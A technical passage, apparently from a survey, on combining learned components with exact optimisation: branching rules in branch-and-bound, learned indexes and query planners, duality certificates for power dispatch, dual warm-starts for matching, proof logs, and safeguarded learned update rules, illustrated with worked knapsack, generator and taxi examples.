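4. Prune a node if it has no feasible answer, if its relaxed answer is already whole, or if its bound is no better than the incumbent, which is the best whole answer so far.

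If the solver branches on C first, it needs five nodes:

| Node | Best relaxed answer | Value | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | A and two thirds of C | 14 | Branches on C |
| C packed | C and four fifths of A | 14 | Branches on A |
| C and A packed | None, since they weigh 8 | – | Prunes |
| C packed, A left out | C and B | 13 | Records 13 as the incumbent |
| C left out | A and half of B | 13.5 | Prunes |

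The solver can prune the last node because all values are whole numbers, so a bound of 13.5 means no selection there is worth more than 13.

If it branches on B first, the node with B packed gives the answer 13 immediately. But the node without B still has a bound of 14, and the solver has to branch on A and then on C to rule out anything better. That takes seven nodes, and the answer is again 13. (A and C have the same value per unit of weight, so the relaxed problem can have several best answers. These counts assume that the solver picks a whole one if there is one.)

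### Why the branching choice can't change the answer

Suppose the solver branches on a whole-number variable $x_j$ whose relaxed value is $v$. The two subproblems add the constraints

$$x_j\le\lfloor v\rfloor\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_j\ge\lfloor v\rfloor+1,$$

where $\lfloor v\rfloor$ is $v$ rounded down. Every whole number satisfies exactly one of them, so branching loses no feasible answer. Pruning removes only nodes that contain nothing better than the incumbent. At every moment, therefore, either the incumbent is optimal or an optimal answer lies in a node that the solver hasn't processed yet. Once no such nodes remain, the incumbent must be optimal.

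This argument holds however the solver chose $j$, even if it used an untrained network or a random number generator. The search must also finish, which it does if each whole-number variable has a finite range and every branching step narrows the chosen variable's range in both subproblems. The search might run forever if the rule could keep choosing variables whose values are already settled. Solvers therefore give the rule a list of permitted candidates, usually the variables with fractional values in the relaxed answer. B was not fractional at the start of the example, so most solvers would not have listed it. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis, 2026) cites research in which branching on non-fractional variables sometimes gave smaller trees, but in the knapsack example it gives a larger one.

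The choice can greatly affect speed. In *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound*, Strang, Alès and colleagues (2025) compared several rules on large set-covering problems, where the task is to find the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every required element. Random branching took 842 seconds on average, the default rule of the open-source solver SCIP took 48, and a neural network took 23.

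### Node order and cutting planes

A learned component can also choose which node to process next. In the knapsack example, the solver needed five nodes because it explored the branch with C before the one without it. In the opposite order, it would not yet have the answer of 13 to prune with and would need nine. The final answer is the same in either order because the solver still has to process or prune every node.

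Solvers also choose cutting planes, or cuts, which are extra constraints that every whole answer satisfies but some relaxed answers violate. A and C are too heavy to pack together, as are A and B, so $x_A+x_C\le1$ and $x_A+x_B\le1$ are both valid cuts. Adding both lowers the bound from 14 to 13 and makes the relaxed answer B and C, so the solver finishes without branching. Solvers can generate far more valid cuts than they can use, and a network can safely choose among them.

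The network must not create cuts or prune nodes based on its own predictions. If it added the invalid cut $x_B+x_C\le1$, the solver would return A alone, worth 10, and report it as optimal.

### Learning to branch

Most learned branching rules imitate strong branching, a classical rule that tries out every candidate before choosing one. For each candidate $j$, it solves the relaxed problem in both subproblems and measures how much the bound tightens, $\Delta_j^-$ in one and $\Delta_j^+$ in the other. The usual score is

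$$s_j=\max(\Delta_j^-,\varepsilon)\cdot\max(\Delta_j^+,\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number. Strong branching usually produces small trees, but solving two linear programs per candidate at every node is too slow. It is also only a heuristic. In the knapsack, B would score twice as high as C, although branching on B gives the larger tree. Strang and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the small trees come mainly from information the solver gains while solving all those linear programs, and a network that copies only the choices doesn't get this benefit.

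In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) were the first to beat the default branching rule of an essentially complete modern solver with a learned one. They represented each node's relaxed problem as a graph with one point per variable and one per constraint, linking each variable to the constraints that contain it. Their network passes information from variables to constraints and back, then gives each candidate variable a probability. They trained it on 100,000 strong-branching decisions from 10,000 small problems.

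They tested it on four problem families that later researchers have kept using: set covering, combinatorial auctions, facility location and maximum independent set. In a combinatorial auction, the task is to accept the most valuable compatible bids on bundles of goods. In facility location, it is to choose which warehouses to open, and in maximum independent set, it is to find the largest group of points in a graph with no two linked. The network's first choice matched strong branching only 57 to 71% of the time, but on medium-sized problems it cut SCIP's average solving time from 60 to 42 seconds for set covering, from 17 to 10 for auctions and from 156 to 121 for facility location. On medium-sized independent-set problems it was slower, taking 193 seconds to SCIP's 111.

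These times depended on a graphics processor, which solvers don't normally use. Bayramoğlu and colleagues repeated the comparison and also tried a simpler model, a weighted sum of features and products of features, with 300 to 630 parameters compared to the graph network's 64,000. The table shows average times in seconds on large problems.

| Problem family | SCIP's default rule | Graph network, ordinary processor | Graph network, graphics processor | Small model, ordinary processor |
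|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 1,281 | 3,250 | 1,515 | 1,205 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 137 | 160 | 120 | 103 |
| Facility location | 633 | 717 | 640 | 561 |
| Maximum independent set | 1,173 | 1,982 | 1,818 | 500 |

On an ordinary processor, the small model was faster than SCIP in all four families, by 6% to 57%, while the graph network was slower in all four. Part of the small model's lead over the graph network comes from training on large problems, since the graph network was trained only on small ones. But a version of the small model trained only on small problems was also faster than SCIP on average in every family.

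Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Branch*, went further towards simple rules. They had a language model write short scoring formulas, then tuned the coefficients by running the solver on eight training problems per family. They tuned them to minimise the number of nodes rather than to match strong branching. On small independent-set problems, the resulting formula agreed with strong branching only 25% of the time, but on the hardest ones it took an average of 1,512 seconds, compared with 2,344 for SCIP's default rule. On the hardest auction problems, it was about 10% slower than SCIP.

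A better rule also has to be quick to evaluate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-Structured Decision Learning for Branch-and-Bound in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, trained one network to choose both the next node and the branching variable from a record of the search so far. On larger problems, it processed fewer nodes than any other practical rule they tested in all four problem families. It was the fastest for facility location and independent sets. For set covering, the network processed 403 nodes compared with 667 for a classical rule, but took 37 seconds instead of 26 because it spent more than twice as long on each node.

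Other researchers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a rule for producing small trees and so doesn't limit it to imitating strong branching. Strang and colleagues' rule of this type was the best of four in their tests on problems of the training size, though overall it was slightly slower than the imitation network. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2026) describes a rule that learns a model of how the search will develop and uses it to look ahead. This rule outperformed earlier reinforcement-learning rules on four standard problem families.

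Many of these comparisons used a restricted solver. Gasse, Bayramoğlu, Strang and Liu, each with their colleagues, turned off SCIP's restarts and allowed cuts only at the first node. This makes branching rules easier to compare, but the savings may differ in a solver with all its features switched on.

### Unfamiliar problems

A learned rule can lose its advantage on problems unlike those in its training data. *Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization* (Ben Mhamed, Kamal-Idrissi and El Fallah Seghrouchni, 2025) argues that imitation learning tends to overfit to its examples and generalises poorly to problems with a different structure. Hou and colleagues tested each of their four formulas on the three problem families it was not designed for. The formulas were faster than SCIP's default rule in six of these twelve combinations and slower in the other six. The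 facility-location formula took 70 seconds on independent-set problems, compared with 24 seconds for SCIP's default rule.

A learned rule can also perform poorly just because problems are larger than those it was trained on. Strang and colleagues tested this on multiple-knapsack problems, in which items go into several knapsacks. On the larger problems, their learned rule took 109 seconds, compared with 71 for random branching and 22 for SCIP.

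Other results are more encouraging. *Towards Better Branching Policies* (2026) reports that a network that processes the sequence of branching decisions beat all earlier neural rules on real-world problems and was more efficient than SCIP. But none of these results bounds the time a new problem will take, and Hou and colleagues note that such performance guarantees remain extremely difficult to prove. Users can limit the time lost to a poor learned rule by running it alongside a classical rule, each on its own copy of the problem, and stopping when either finishes. The total computing work is then at most about twice what the faster rule needs alone.

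### Compilers and databases

A compiler can translate a program into machine code in many ways that preserve the program's meaning. MLGO, a framework for the LLVM compiler, uses learned components to choose among some of them. One such choice is whether to inline a function call, which means replacing it with a copy of the function's code. Suppose the function takes 40 bytes and each call takes 5. If the program calls it once, inlining reduces the total from 45 bytes to 40, since the separate function is no longer needed. If the program calls it from three places, inlining all three increases the total from 55 bytes to 120. The real effect is harder to predict because inlining often makes further simplifications possible. A wrong prediction makes the program larger or slower but doesn't change its results.

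Bao applies the same idea to databases. Suppose a shop wants all orders from customers in a small town, and its database contains ten such customers and a million orders. The database can use an index to look up the ten customers' orders, or it can read all the orders and keep the ones that match. Both plans return the same rows, but reading everything takes far longer. Bao gives the database's existing planner different sets of hints, such as a ban on one method of combining tables, and the planner produces a valid plan for each set. A neural network then predicts how long each plan will take, and Bao uses the predictions to choose one.

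Whether two query plans are equivalent depends on how the query's meaning is defined. If a query requests any ten matching orders, two correct plans may return different ones. A poor plan can also be slow enough to cause problems elsewhere in the system. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, describe a hypothetical planner whose estimate of the number of matching rows goes out of date when the database's structure changes. The planner then picks a poor sequence for combining tables, and the next component in the system has no information about what caused the delay.

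### Learned indexes

An index tells a database where to find a key, such as a customer number, in a sorted list. A learned index predicts the position and then searches nearby. Take six keys in positions 0 to 5:

$$10,\;20,\;31,\;39,\;52,\;60.$$

The line $f(k)=k/10-1$ predicts these positions with an error of at most 0.2. For key 39 it predicts 2.9, which rounds to the correct position, 3.

The PGM-index builds such lines with a stated maximum error $\varepsilon$. When one line can't stay within $\varepsilon$ for all the keys, the index starts another, so irregular data requires more lines. A lookup finds the right line, computes the prediction and searches the positions within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\varepsilon$ is 64, this search covers at most 129 positions and needs at most eight comparisons. A binary search of a million keys can need 20, but the learned index also takes some time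 to find the right line.

The guarantee comes from measuring the error on every stored key when building the index, so it holds for any prediction formula. For example, a formula that always predicts position 0 has a maximum error of 5 on the six keys, and the search then covers the whole list.

The measured error applies only to the list on which it was measured. If we insert 33 and 35 into the example, key 39 moves to position 5. A lookup that still searches only one position either side of position 3 would wrongly report that the key doesn't exist. The index must therefore update its error bounds or keep new keys in a separate structure.

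### How a method stops being exact

Some methods let a network make choices that do affect the answer. In Neural Diving, a network predicts values for many of the whole-number variables and fixes some of them, and an ordinary solver chooses the rest. This can make a huge problem manageable, but the solver's proof then covers only the smaller problem. In the knapsack example, a network might fix A as packed because it has the highest value. The solver would then correctly prove that the best value with A packed is 10, 23% below the true optimum. If the network fixed both A and C as packed, there would be no feasible answer.

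Predict-and-search is less rigid. It lets the solver change a limited number of the predicted values. Suppose the network predicts that we should pack A and C and leave out B. The solver then searches only the selections that satisfy

$$(1-x_A)+x_B+(1-x_C)\le\Delta,$$

where the left side counts the differences from the prediction. If $\Delta$ is 1, the best feasible selection is A alone, worth 10. If $\Delta$ is 2, the solver can replace A with B and reach 13. Without knowing the optimum, we can't tell which value of $\Delta$ is large enough.

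Either method becomes exact if the solver later searches everything it left out. For predict-and-search, this means solving the problem again with the left side at least $\Delta+1$. Together, the two searches cover every selection, like two branches of a search tree. The solver can prune the second search immediately if its bound is no better than the answer from the first, but this search often takes most of the time the method was meant to save. It takes less computation to complete a prediction to a feasible answer and give that to the solver as its first incumbent. This speeds up pruning if the incumbent is good and does little harm otherwise.

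Time limits also stop a method from being exact. As Gasse and colleagues explain, an interrupted branch-and-bound search still gives a bound, so it may show that its best answer is within 2% of the optimum. But the learned choices then affect the answer as well as the speed. In the knapsack, a solver that branches on B and stops after three nodes has an answer of 13 and a bound of 14. A solver that branches on C has the same bound after three nodes but hasn't yet found a whole answer, even though branching on C leads to the smaller complete tree.

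Large problems often reach the time limit. On the hardest set-covering problems in the 2019 tests, the graph network finished 70 of 100 runs within an hour and SCIP's default rule finished 65. Hou and colleagues also tested 80 item-placement problems, and no rule finished any of them within an hour. They could therefore compare only the remaining gap between the best answer and the bound, which averaged 0.72 for their formula and 0.81 for SCIP's default rule.

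Finally, a choice that should be harmless can change the answer if the software contains a bug. For example, a compiler might replace $x\times2/2$ with $x$. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but an 8-bit unsigned number wraps around to 0 after 255. If $x$ is 200, doubling it gives 144 instead of 400, and halving that gives 72. If a learned component decided where to apply this replacement, its decisions would change the program's results. A new policy may also expose bugs that earlier testing missed, because it uses combinations of transformations that the old rules rarely produced. In branch-and-bound, rounding errors can similarly make a bound wrong and cause the solver to prune the best answer. This is one reason to have the solver keep a proof log that a separate program can check.

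## Certificates that bound the distance from the best answer

An output layer can make a network's answer feasible, but it doesn't show how much better the best answer would be. Solving the problem exactly would show this, but the network was meant to avoid running a solver. Duality requires less computation. For a minimisation problem, it turns a second set of numbers, the dual solution, into a lower bound on the optimal value. The dual solution is a certificate, which is data that lets a simple independent check confirm a claim about an answer.

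### A lower bound from any price

Suppose a network dispatches the two generators at (65, 35), which costs 2,350 dollars an hour. We can bound the optimum by letting the operator also buy missing power or sell surplus power at a fixed price of $\lambda$ dollars per MWh. This can't raise the lowest possible cost, because every dispatch that meets demand is still available at its old cost. With $\lambda = 28$, the operator would minimise cost by running the first generator at its full 80 MW, leaving the second off and buying the other 20 MW, for a total of 1,600 + 560 = 2,160 dollars. The optimum is therefore at least 2,160 dollars, so (65, 35) is at most 190 dollars above it, compared with an actual excess of 150 dollars.

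The same argument works in symbols. For any dispatch that meets demand, $100-p_1-p_2$ is zero, so adding $\lambda$ times this quantity to the cost changes nothing:

$$
\begin{aligned}
20p_1+30p_2&=100\lambda+(20-\lambda)p_1+(30-\lambda)p_2\\
&\ge 100\lambda+80\min(0,\,20-\lambda)+60\min(0,\,30-\lambda).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line replaces each generator's term with the smallest value it can take within that generator's limits. For $\lambda=28$, it gives $28\times100+(20-28)\times80=2{,}160$.

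The derivation doesn't depend on where $\lambda$ came from, so a guess is as valid as a careful calculation:

| Price (dollars per MWh) | Lower bound on the optimal cost (dollars an hour) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 |
| 28 | 2,160 |
| 30 | 2,200 |
| 35 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | −36,600 |

Any price gives a valid bound, though a bad price gives one too loose to be useful. The best price, 30 dollars, gives a bound equal to the optimum, and every linear program with an optimal solution has a dual solution that does the same. The best price is also what one more MWh would cost, and *PGLearn* (2025), a collection of power-grid data for machine learning, notes that dual solutions are central to how electricity markets set prices. A price of 28 dollars is good enough for a certificate, but if the generators were paid that price, the second one would lose 2 dollars on every MWh.

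Klamkin and colleagues write a general linear program and its dual as

$$\min_x\{c^\top x: Ax\ge b\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{y}\{b^\top y: A^\top y=c,\;y\ge0\}.$$

For any $x$ and $y$ that satisfy their own constraints,

$$c^\top x=y^\top Ax\ge y^\top b .$$

The equality uses $A^\top y=c$, and the inequality uses $Ax\ge b$ and $y\ge0$. This result is called weak duality. The difference $c^\top x-b^\top y$ is the duality gap, which is never smaller than the optimality gap and can be computed without knowing the optimum. As *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) points out, a checker only needs to confirm that $y$ satisfies the dual constraints and evaluate the bound, whichever solver produced $y$.

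The checker must account for the solver's sign convention, because a negative entry in $y$ reverses the inequality for that constraint and can produce a "bound" above the optimum. Vielma, Anderson and Huchette (2026), in *Convex duality contracts for production-grade mathematical optimization*, report that conventions for dual solutions vary widely between solvers, and describe the common definitions that Google uses in its optimisation software to deal with this.

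### Completing a network's prediction

The full dual solution for the generators includes the price $\lambda$ and two non-negative numbers for each generator $i$, $z_i^l$ for its lower limit and $z_i^u$ for its upper limit. These must satisfy $\lambda+z_i^l-z_i^u=c_i$, where $c_i$ is the generator's cost per MWh. A network that predicted all five numbers separately would almost never satisfy both generators' equations.

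Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024), in *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization*, let the network predict only part of the dual solution and calculate the rest. For variables with lower and upper limits, the formula is

$$z_i^l=\max(0,\,c_i-\lambda),\qquad z_i^u=\max(0,\,\lambda-c_i).$$

At a price of 28 dollars, this gives $z_1^u=8$ and $z_2^l=2$, and the other two numbers are zero. The bound is $100\times28-80\times8=2{,}160$, as before. No other completion gives a better bound at this price. The only alternatives add an equal amount to both of a generator's numbers. For example, adding 1 to both of the first generator's numbers lowers the bound to 2,080.

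Completing a dispatch could push a generator over its limit, but a dual solution can be completed without this risk because the added numbers have no upper limit and can absorb any difference between the price and the cost.

The price attached to an equality constraint can be any number. Prices for inequality constraints must have the right sign, which a layer can ensure by replacing negative numbers with zero. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck also give formulas for other kinds of convex problem, including those with quadratic costs. Where no formula exists, the layer must solve a smaller optimisation problem, which is typically too slow for large problems. To avoid this, they suggest giving every variable large artificial limits so that the formula above applies, but this can weaken the bound badly. For example, if the first generator's limit were 10,000 MW instead of 80 MW, a price of 28 dollars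 would give a bound of −77,200.

Training doesn't need solved examples, because the network can learn to make the bound as high as possible. When the price is 28 dollars, raising it by one dollar raises the bound by 20 dollars, because the operator would still have to buy 20 MW. The bound keeps rising at this rate until the price reaches 30 dollars.

Tanneau and Van Hentenryck tested the method on knapsack problems that allow fractions of items. The bounds differed from the optimum by 0.07 to 1.93% on average and by at most 3.31%. Using DC3's correction steps on the dual problem instead gave average differences of 20 to 275%. On production-planning problems, the new method's bounds differed from the optimum by 0.23 to 1.03% on average, but by 22% in the worst case. The networks were about a thousand times faster than commercial solvers, although the networks ran on a graphics processor and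 the solvers on a single processor core.

The method applies only to convex problems. For problems with whole-number variables, it bounds only the relaxed problem. In the earlier knapsack with items A, B and C, the relaxed optimum is 14, so even a perfect price gives a bound of 14, although the best selection is worth only 13.

Such a bound is still useful inside branch-and-bound, because a solver can safely prune a node using a bound calculated from a network's price. At the node without item C, a price of 1.8 per unit of weight gives an upper bound of

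$$7\times1.8+\max(0,\,10-5\times1.8)+\max(0,\,7-4\times1.8)=13.6 .$$

Since all values are whole numbers, no solution at this node can beat 13. *Neural Dual Bounds* (2026) applies this idea to finding the most probable state of a system of linked random variables. It argues that a learned bound that is even occasionally wrong would be useless for pruning.

### Calling the solver only when the gap is too large

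Klamkin and colleagues combine a network that outputs a feasible dispatch with a second that outputs a valid dual solution. If the duality gap is within a tolerance the user chooses, their method returns the dispatch. Otherwise, it runs a classical solver. Every answer is therefore within that tolerance of the optimum, however badly the networks perform.

They divide the gap by the lower bound because they don't know the optimum. For (65, 35) and a price of 28 dollars, this gives 190/2,160, or 8.8%, while the true optimality gap is 6.8%. With a tolerance of 5%, the solver would take over. It would also take over, unnecessarily, if the dispatch were good but the price poor. For example, at a tolerance of 2%, a price of 25 dollars is too far off to certify even the optimal dispatch (80, 20).

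They tested the method on 240,000 economic-dispatch problems per grid, enough to simulate 10,000 versions of a day hour by hour. They calculated the solver's times by assuming that 24 processors share the work perfectly.

| Nodes in the grid | Solver alone | Speed-up at 0.5% tolerance | Speed-up at 1% | Speed-up at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 91 s | 2 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 | 200 s | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
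| 9,241 | 711 s | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

Speed-ups this large are only possible if the solver is rarely needed. If 1% of the problems went to the solver and each took the average time to solve, the speed-up couldn't exceed 100. By the same calculation, a speed-up of 925 means that at most about one problem in a thousand went to the solver.

The figures at 0.5% are low because the training loss ignored any gap already below 1%. Networks trained to reduce every gap were 82 to 168 times faster than the solver at a 0.5% tolerance, but slower than the other networks at 2%. Training took 28 to 70 minutes. The solver alone could have finished 6 to 19 such batches in that time, so the method saves time only for users who solve many of them.

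The certificate also helps prevent transmission line overloads, which this model penalises but does not forbid. A dispatch that needlessly overloads a line has a high cost and therefore a large gap, so the method usually rejects it. The method can still accept a small overload if the penalty fits within the tolerance.

The tolerance doesn't limit the running time, so if conditions change and most of the networks' answers fail the test, the 9,241-node batch takes about 12 minutes again instead of less than a second. *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) uses past errors to narrow the gaps, which would let more answers pass, but the tighter bounds hold only with a chosen probability.

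These dispatch problems use a linear approximation of power flow. The full equations for alternating current (AC) make the problem non-convex, so a certificate has to come from a convex relaxation. Rafiei and Chevalier (2026), in *Activate the Dual Cones*, derive a function that guarantees a lower bound on the generation cost for the AC problem. They prove that certain dual constraints hold with equality at the optimum, which lets them calculate some dual variables from the others. On grids of 3 to 1,354 nodes, their formulation gave the same bounds as an established solver. On the largest grid, the general-purpose solver Knitro was 45 times faster with their formulation than with the standard one, although they claim no advantage over solvers built for such relaxations. Their method has no learned component, but it could make dual predictions easier to complete, though any difference between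 the relaxed optimum and the true one would remain.

### Predicted prices as a head start for matching

A dual prediction can also speed up a solver that finds the exact optimum. Suppose two taxis have to collect two passengers, and the table shows the driving times in minutes.

| | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi A | 2 | 5 |
| Taxi B | 3 | 9 |

The best plan sends A to passenger 2 and B to passenger 1, for a total of 8 minutes. A dual solution gives each taxi a number $u_i$ and each passenger a number $v_j$, with $u_i+v_j\le C_{ij}$ for every driving time $C_{ij}$. Every plan uses each taxi and each passenger once, so its total time is at least the sum of all four numbers. If a plan uses only tight pairs, meaning those with $u_i+v_j=C_{ij}$, its total equals this sum, so it is optimal.

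If a network predicts 0 for taxi A and 1 for taxi B, we can complete the dual solution by giving each passenger the largest permitted number:

$$v_j=\min_i\,(C_{ij}-u_i).$$

This gives 2 and 5. The tight pairs include taxi A with passenger 2 and taxi B with passenger 1, so the algorithm finds the best plan immediately. A worse prediction of 0 and 5 gives −2 and 4, which leaves only taxi B with tight pairs. The Hungarian method, a classical matching algorithm, then raises taxi A's number by 1, which makes its pair with passenger 2 tight. The algorithm returns the same plan after one more step.

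Dinitz, Im and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Matchings via Learned Duals*, proved how the running time depends on the prediction. They learn one set of dual values from past problems and reduce some of them where they violate a constraint in the new one. This repair takes time proportional to the size of the problem and leaves the values at most three times as far from an optimal dual solution as before. If all costs are whole numbers, each round of the matching algorithm raises the dual total by at least 1, so the number of rounds can't exceed the remaining distance $\|y-y^\star\|_1$. For $n$ points and $m$ possible pairs, the running time is at most proportional to

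$$\min\big(m\sqrt n\,\|y-y^\star\|_1,\;mn\big),$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The second term is the Hungarian method's usual bound, so a bad prediction can't make the guarantee worse.

The theorem guarantees an improvement only when the total error is below about $\sqrt n$. With 10,000 points, the total error must be less than 100, and since the dual values are whole numbers, at least 99% of them must be exactly right. Dinitz and colleagues nevertheless found that their method was significantly faster in experiments.

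Yavlovich, Agbaria and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts*, predict new values for each problem and complete them with the minimum formula above, so the values need no separate repair. Starting from these values, a standard exact algorithm could match about 76% of the rows immediately, compared with 26% from its usual starting point. On random problems with 16,384 rows, the whole method was about 2 to 2.5 times faster than two widely used solvers. It was 1.3 to 1.8 times faster on road distances in seven cities, and 1.25 times faster than the better of the two solvers on large problems from video tracking. The 2021 approach of using one set of values for all problems gave little or no benefit in their tests.

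If the prediction produces fewer than 1.2 tight pairs per row on average, the method discards it and starts the solver normally. The worst-case running time still grows with the cube of the problem's size, but a bad prediction that passes this test could make an individual run slower.

These speed-ups are much smaller than the thousandfold ones for dispatch because the exact algorithm still has to run every time. On the largest random problems, it accounted for 93% of the running time.

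*Exact Optimal Transport by Matching* (2026) uses a dual solution to avoid some of this work. It searches only a limited pool of promising pairs, then repairs the dual solution so that it is valid for all pairs, which bounds how much better a full search could do. If the pool for the taxis contained only A with passenger 1 and B with passenger 2, the plan would take 11 minutes. One dual solution for this pool assigns 2 to taxi A, 9 to taxi B and 0 to both passengers. The numbers for taxi B and passenger 1 add up to 9, which is too high because that trip takes only 3 minutes. Lowering passenger 1's number to −6 repairs this. All four numbers then add up to 5, so no plan can take less than 5 minutes. The 11-minute plan is therefore at most 6 minutes longer than the best plan, and the actual difference is 3 minutes.

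### The worst case of a trained network

A duality gap applies to only one answer, but an engineer may want to know before installing a neural network how bad its worst answer could be, especially if there will be no time to call a solver. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* shows how to calculate this with mixed-integer programs. For a given neural network and range of inputs, these programs find the largest constraint violation, the greatest distance from an optimal answer and the largest optimality gap.

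The calculation is difficult because the program needs a yes-or-no variable for every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. With 50 such variables, there are about $10^{15}$ combinations. Branch-and-bound can rule out most of them, but the solving time still grows quickly with the size of the network.

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* covers grids of up to 300 nodes. The worst cases were up to ten times as bad as the worst that conventional testing found. They occurred at the edges of the training range, so training the network on a wider range of inputs than it would face in use made them less severe.

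Exact calculations haven't scaled much further, and the search by Chen and colleagues ran out of time on a grid with 1,354 nodes. AC power flow is even harder, and *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) quotes researchers who couldn't find the worst line overload on a 39-node grid within five hours. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* reports that exact methods are typically limited to moderately sized networks with linear constraints.

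By comparison, Klamkin and colleagues' networks produced a dispatch and a lower bound for a 9,241-node grid in about 3 microseconds per problem when run in a batch. This speed makes their method the more practical choice if a solver is available as a fallback. The duality gap can show that an answer is poor, but a solver is needed to replace it.

### Rounding errors and proof logs

So far, "exact" has meant mathematically exact. But most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to about 16 digits, and they accept small constraint violations, often up to one millionth. Even violations this small can matter. For example, a model might use the constraint $p\le1{,}000{,}000\,x$, where $p$ is a power station's output in MW, to ensure that the station produces nothing when it is switched off ($x=0$). A solver that accepts $x=0.000001$ as zero would let the station produce 1 MW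 while switched off.

Solvers can also get the answer wrong. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that the commercial solver Gurobi wrongly claimed to have found the optimum nine times, on four problems. The tests covered hundreds of problems, so the error rate was low, but nothing in the solver's output would have revealed the mistakes.

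For a linear program with bounded variables, we can avoid rounding errors in the certificate by calculating the bound with exact fractions. This takes fairly little computation because the completion formula needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparison. If rounding slightly changes the network's dual values, the bound also changes slightly but is still valid.

Whole-number problems need more, because every pruning decision has to be correct. Some solvers can run the entire search in exact fractions, which removes rounding errors but not programming errors. The same 2025 tests found four wrong results from an exact version of SCIP. A proof log is more reliable, because the program that checks it can be much simpler than the solver.

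VIPR, which *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) describes, is a format for such proofs. As *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) explains, each new constraint in the proof comes with the method used to derive it, the data for that method and any assumptions it depends on. For the knapsack, a proof that no selection is worth more than 13 could have four steps:

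1. Assume that C is left out. Add 1.75 times the weight limit, 1.25 times $x_A\le1$ and 0.75 times $x_C\le0$. The result is $10x_A+7x_B+6x_C\le13.5$, and the left side is a whole number, so it is at most 13.
2. Assume that C is packed and A is left out. The value is then at most 7 + 6 = 13.
3. Assume that C and A are both packed. They weigh 8, which is over the limit, so this case is impossible.
4. Each item is either packed or left out, so the limit of 13 holds without any assumptions.

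The checker only has to repeat this arithmetic and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. The proof doesn't depend on why the solver branched on C, so it is equally valid if a neural network made that choice.

The overhead of such proofs varies widely. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) gives two overhead figures, 47.1% and 57.7%, for producing and verifying VIPR certificates on 49 benchmark problems. The baseline is a solver that already uses fractions, which are slower than floating-point numbers. VIPR allows only elementary reasoning steps, which keeps the checker simple but means the solver must do more work to write the proof.

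Other formats allow more powerful steps. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) measured an overhead of less than 6% for recording how a program simplifies a problem before solving it. In the hitting-set tests, recording a full proof added 10.7% to the median running time, but at least doubled the time for the slowest tenth of problems. Checking typically took almost six times as long as solving. Of the 741 problems solved with proof logging, 712 had proofs that the checker confirmed within ten hours. An operator who needs a new dispatch every five minutes would have to act before such a check finished, but a planner choosing where to build a power line could wait for it.

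## Learned update rules that are forced to converge

Many solvers start from a rough answer and improve it by repeating a simple step. Πnet's projection and the solver OSQP both work this way. The best-known method of this type is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the current point $x_k$ a little way downhill:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta\,\nabla f(x_k).$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the objective $f$, and $\eta$ is the step size. For $f(x)=x^2/2$ the gradient is $x$, so a step size of ½ halves $x$ at each step. Starting from 8, the method gives 4, 2, 1 and so on, converging to the minimum at 0.

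Larger problems can need thousands of steps. Someone who solves many similar problems can train an update rule that reaches a solution in fewer steps. Training runs the rule for a fixed number of steps on example problems, measures the quality of the final points and adjusts the rule's parameters. Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, trace the idea to a 2010 paper by Gregor and LeCun, who replaced fixed numbers in a classical algorithm with learned ones and cut the computation it needed about 20-fold.

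### Why a learned rule can fail

A bad learned choice in branch-and-bound only slows the search, but a learned update rule produces the answer itself, so a bad rule can return a useless answer. If all the training problems have the objective $x^2/2$, the best step size for gradient descent is 1, which reaches the minimum in a single step. On a new problem with the objective $3x^2/2$, the gradient is $3x$, and the same step size turns 8 into −16, then 32, then −64.

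A rule can also fail on familiar problems if it runs for longer than it did in training. In *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022) trained a neural network to choose the updates for training a smaller network, using runs of 100 steps. On the same dataset and type of small network, the learned rule was faster than gradient descent at first but began to diverge after about 1,000 steps.

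More training runs can't show that a learned update rule converges, because convergence concerns infinitely many steps. Sucker and Ochs (2024), in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, point out that this also prevents the usual proofs from working. The behaviour observed in training depends heavily on where the runs start and when they stop.

### Accepting or rejecting each suggestion

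Heaton and colleagues' method, Safe-L2O, treats the learned rule's output as a suggestion. It also needs a fallback $T$, which is one step of a classical algorithm such as gradient descent. The residual of a point $y$ is the distance that the fallback would move it,

$$\|y-T(y)\|,$$

and it is zero exactly at the solutions. The method accepts a suggestion if its residual is at most $\alpha\mu_k$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number below 1 and $\mu_k$ is a reference value based on earlier residuals. Otherwise it discards the suggestion and applies the fallback to the current point.

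Suppose the objective is again $x^2/2$ and the fallback halves $x$. The starting point 8 has a residual of 4, since the fallback would move it from 8 to 4. Let $\alpha$ be 0.9. The reference starts at 4 and is then the residual of the last point that passed the test.

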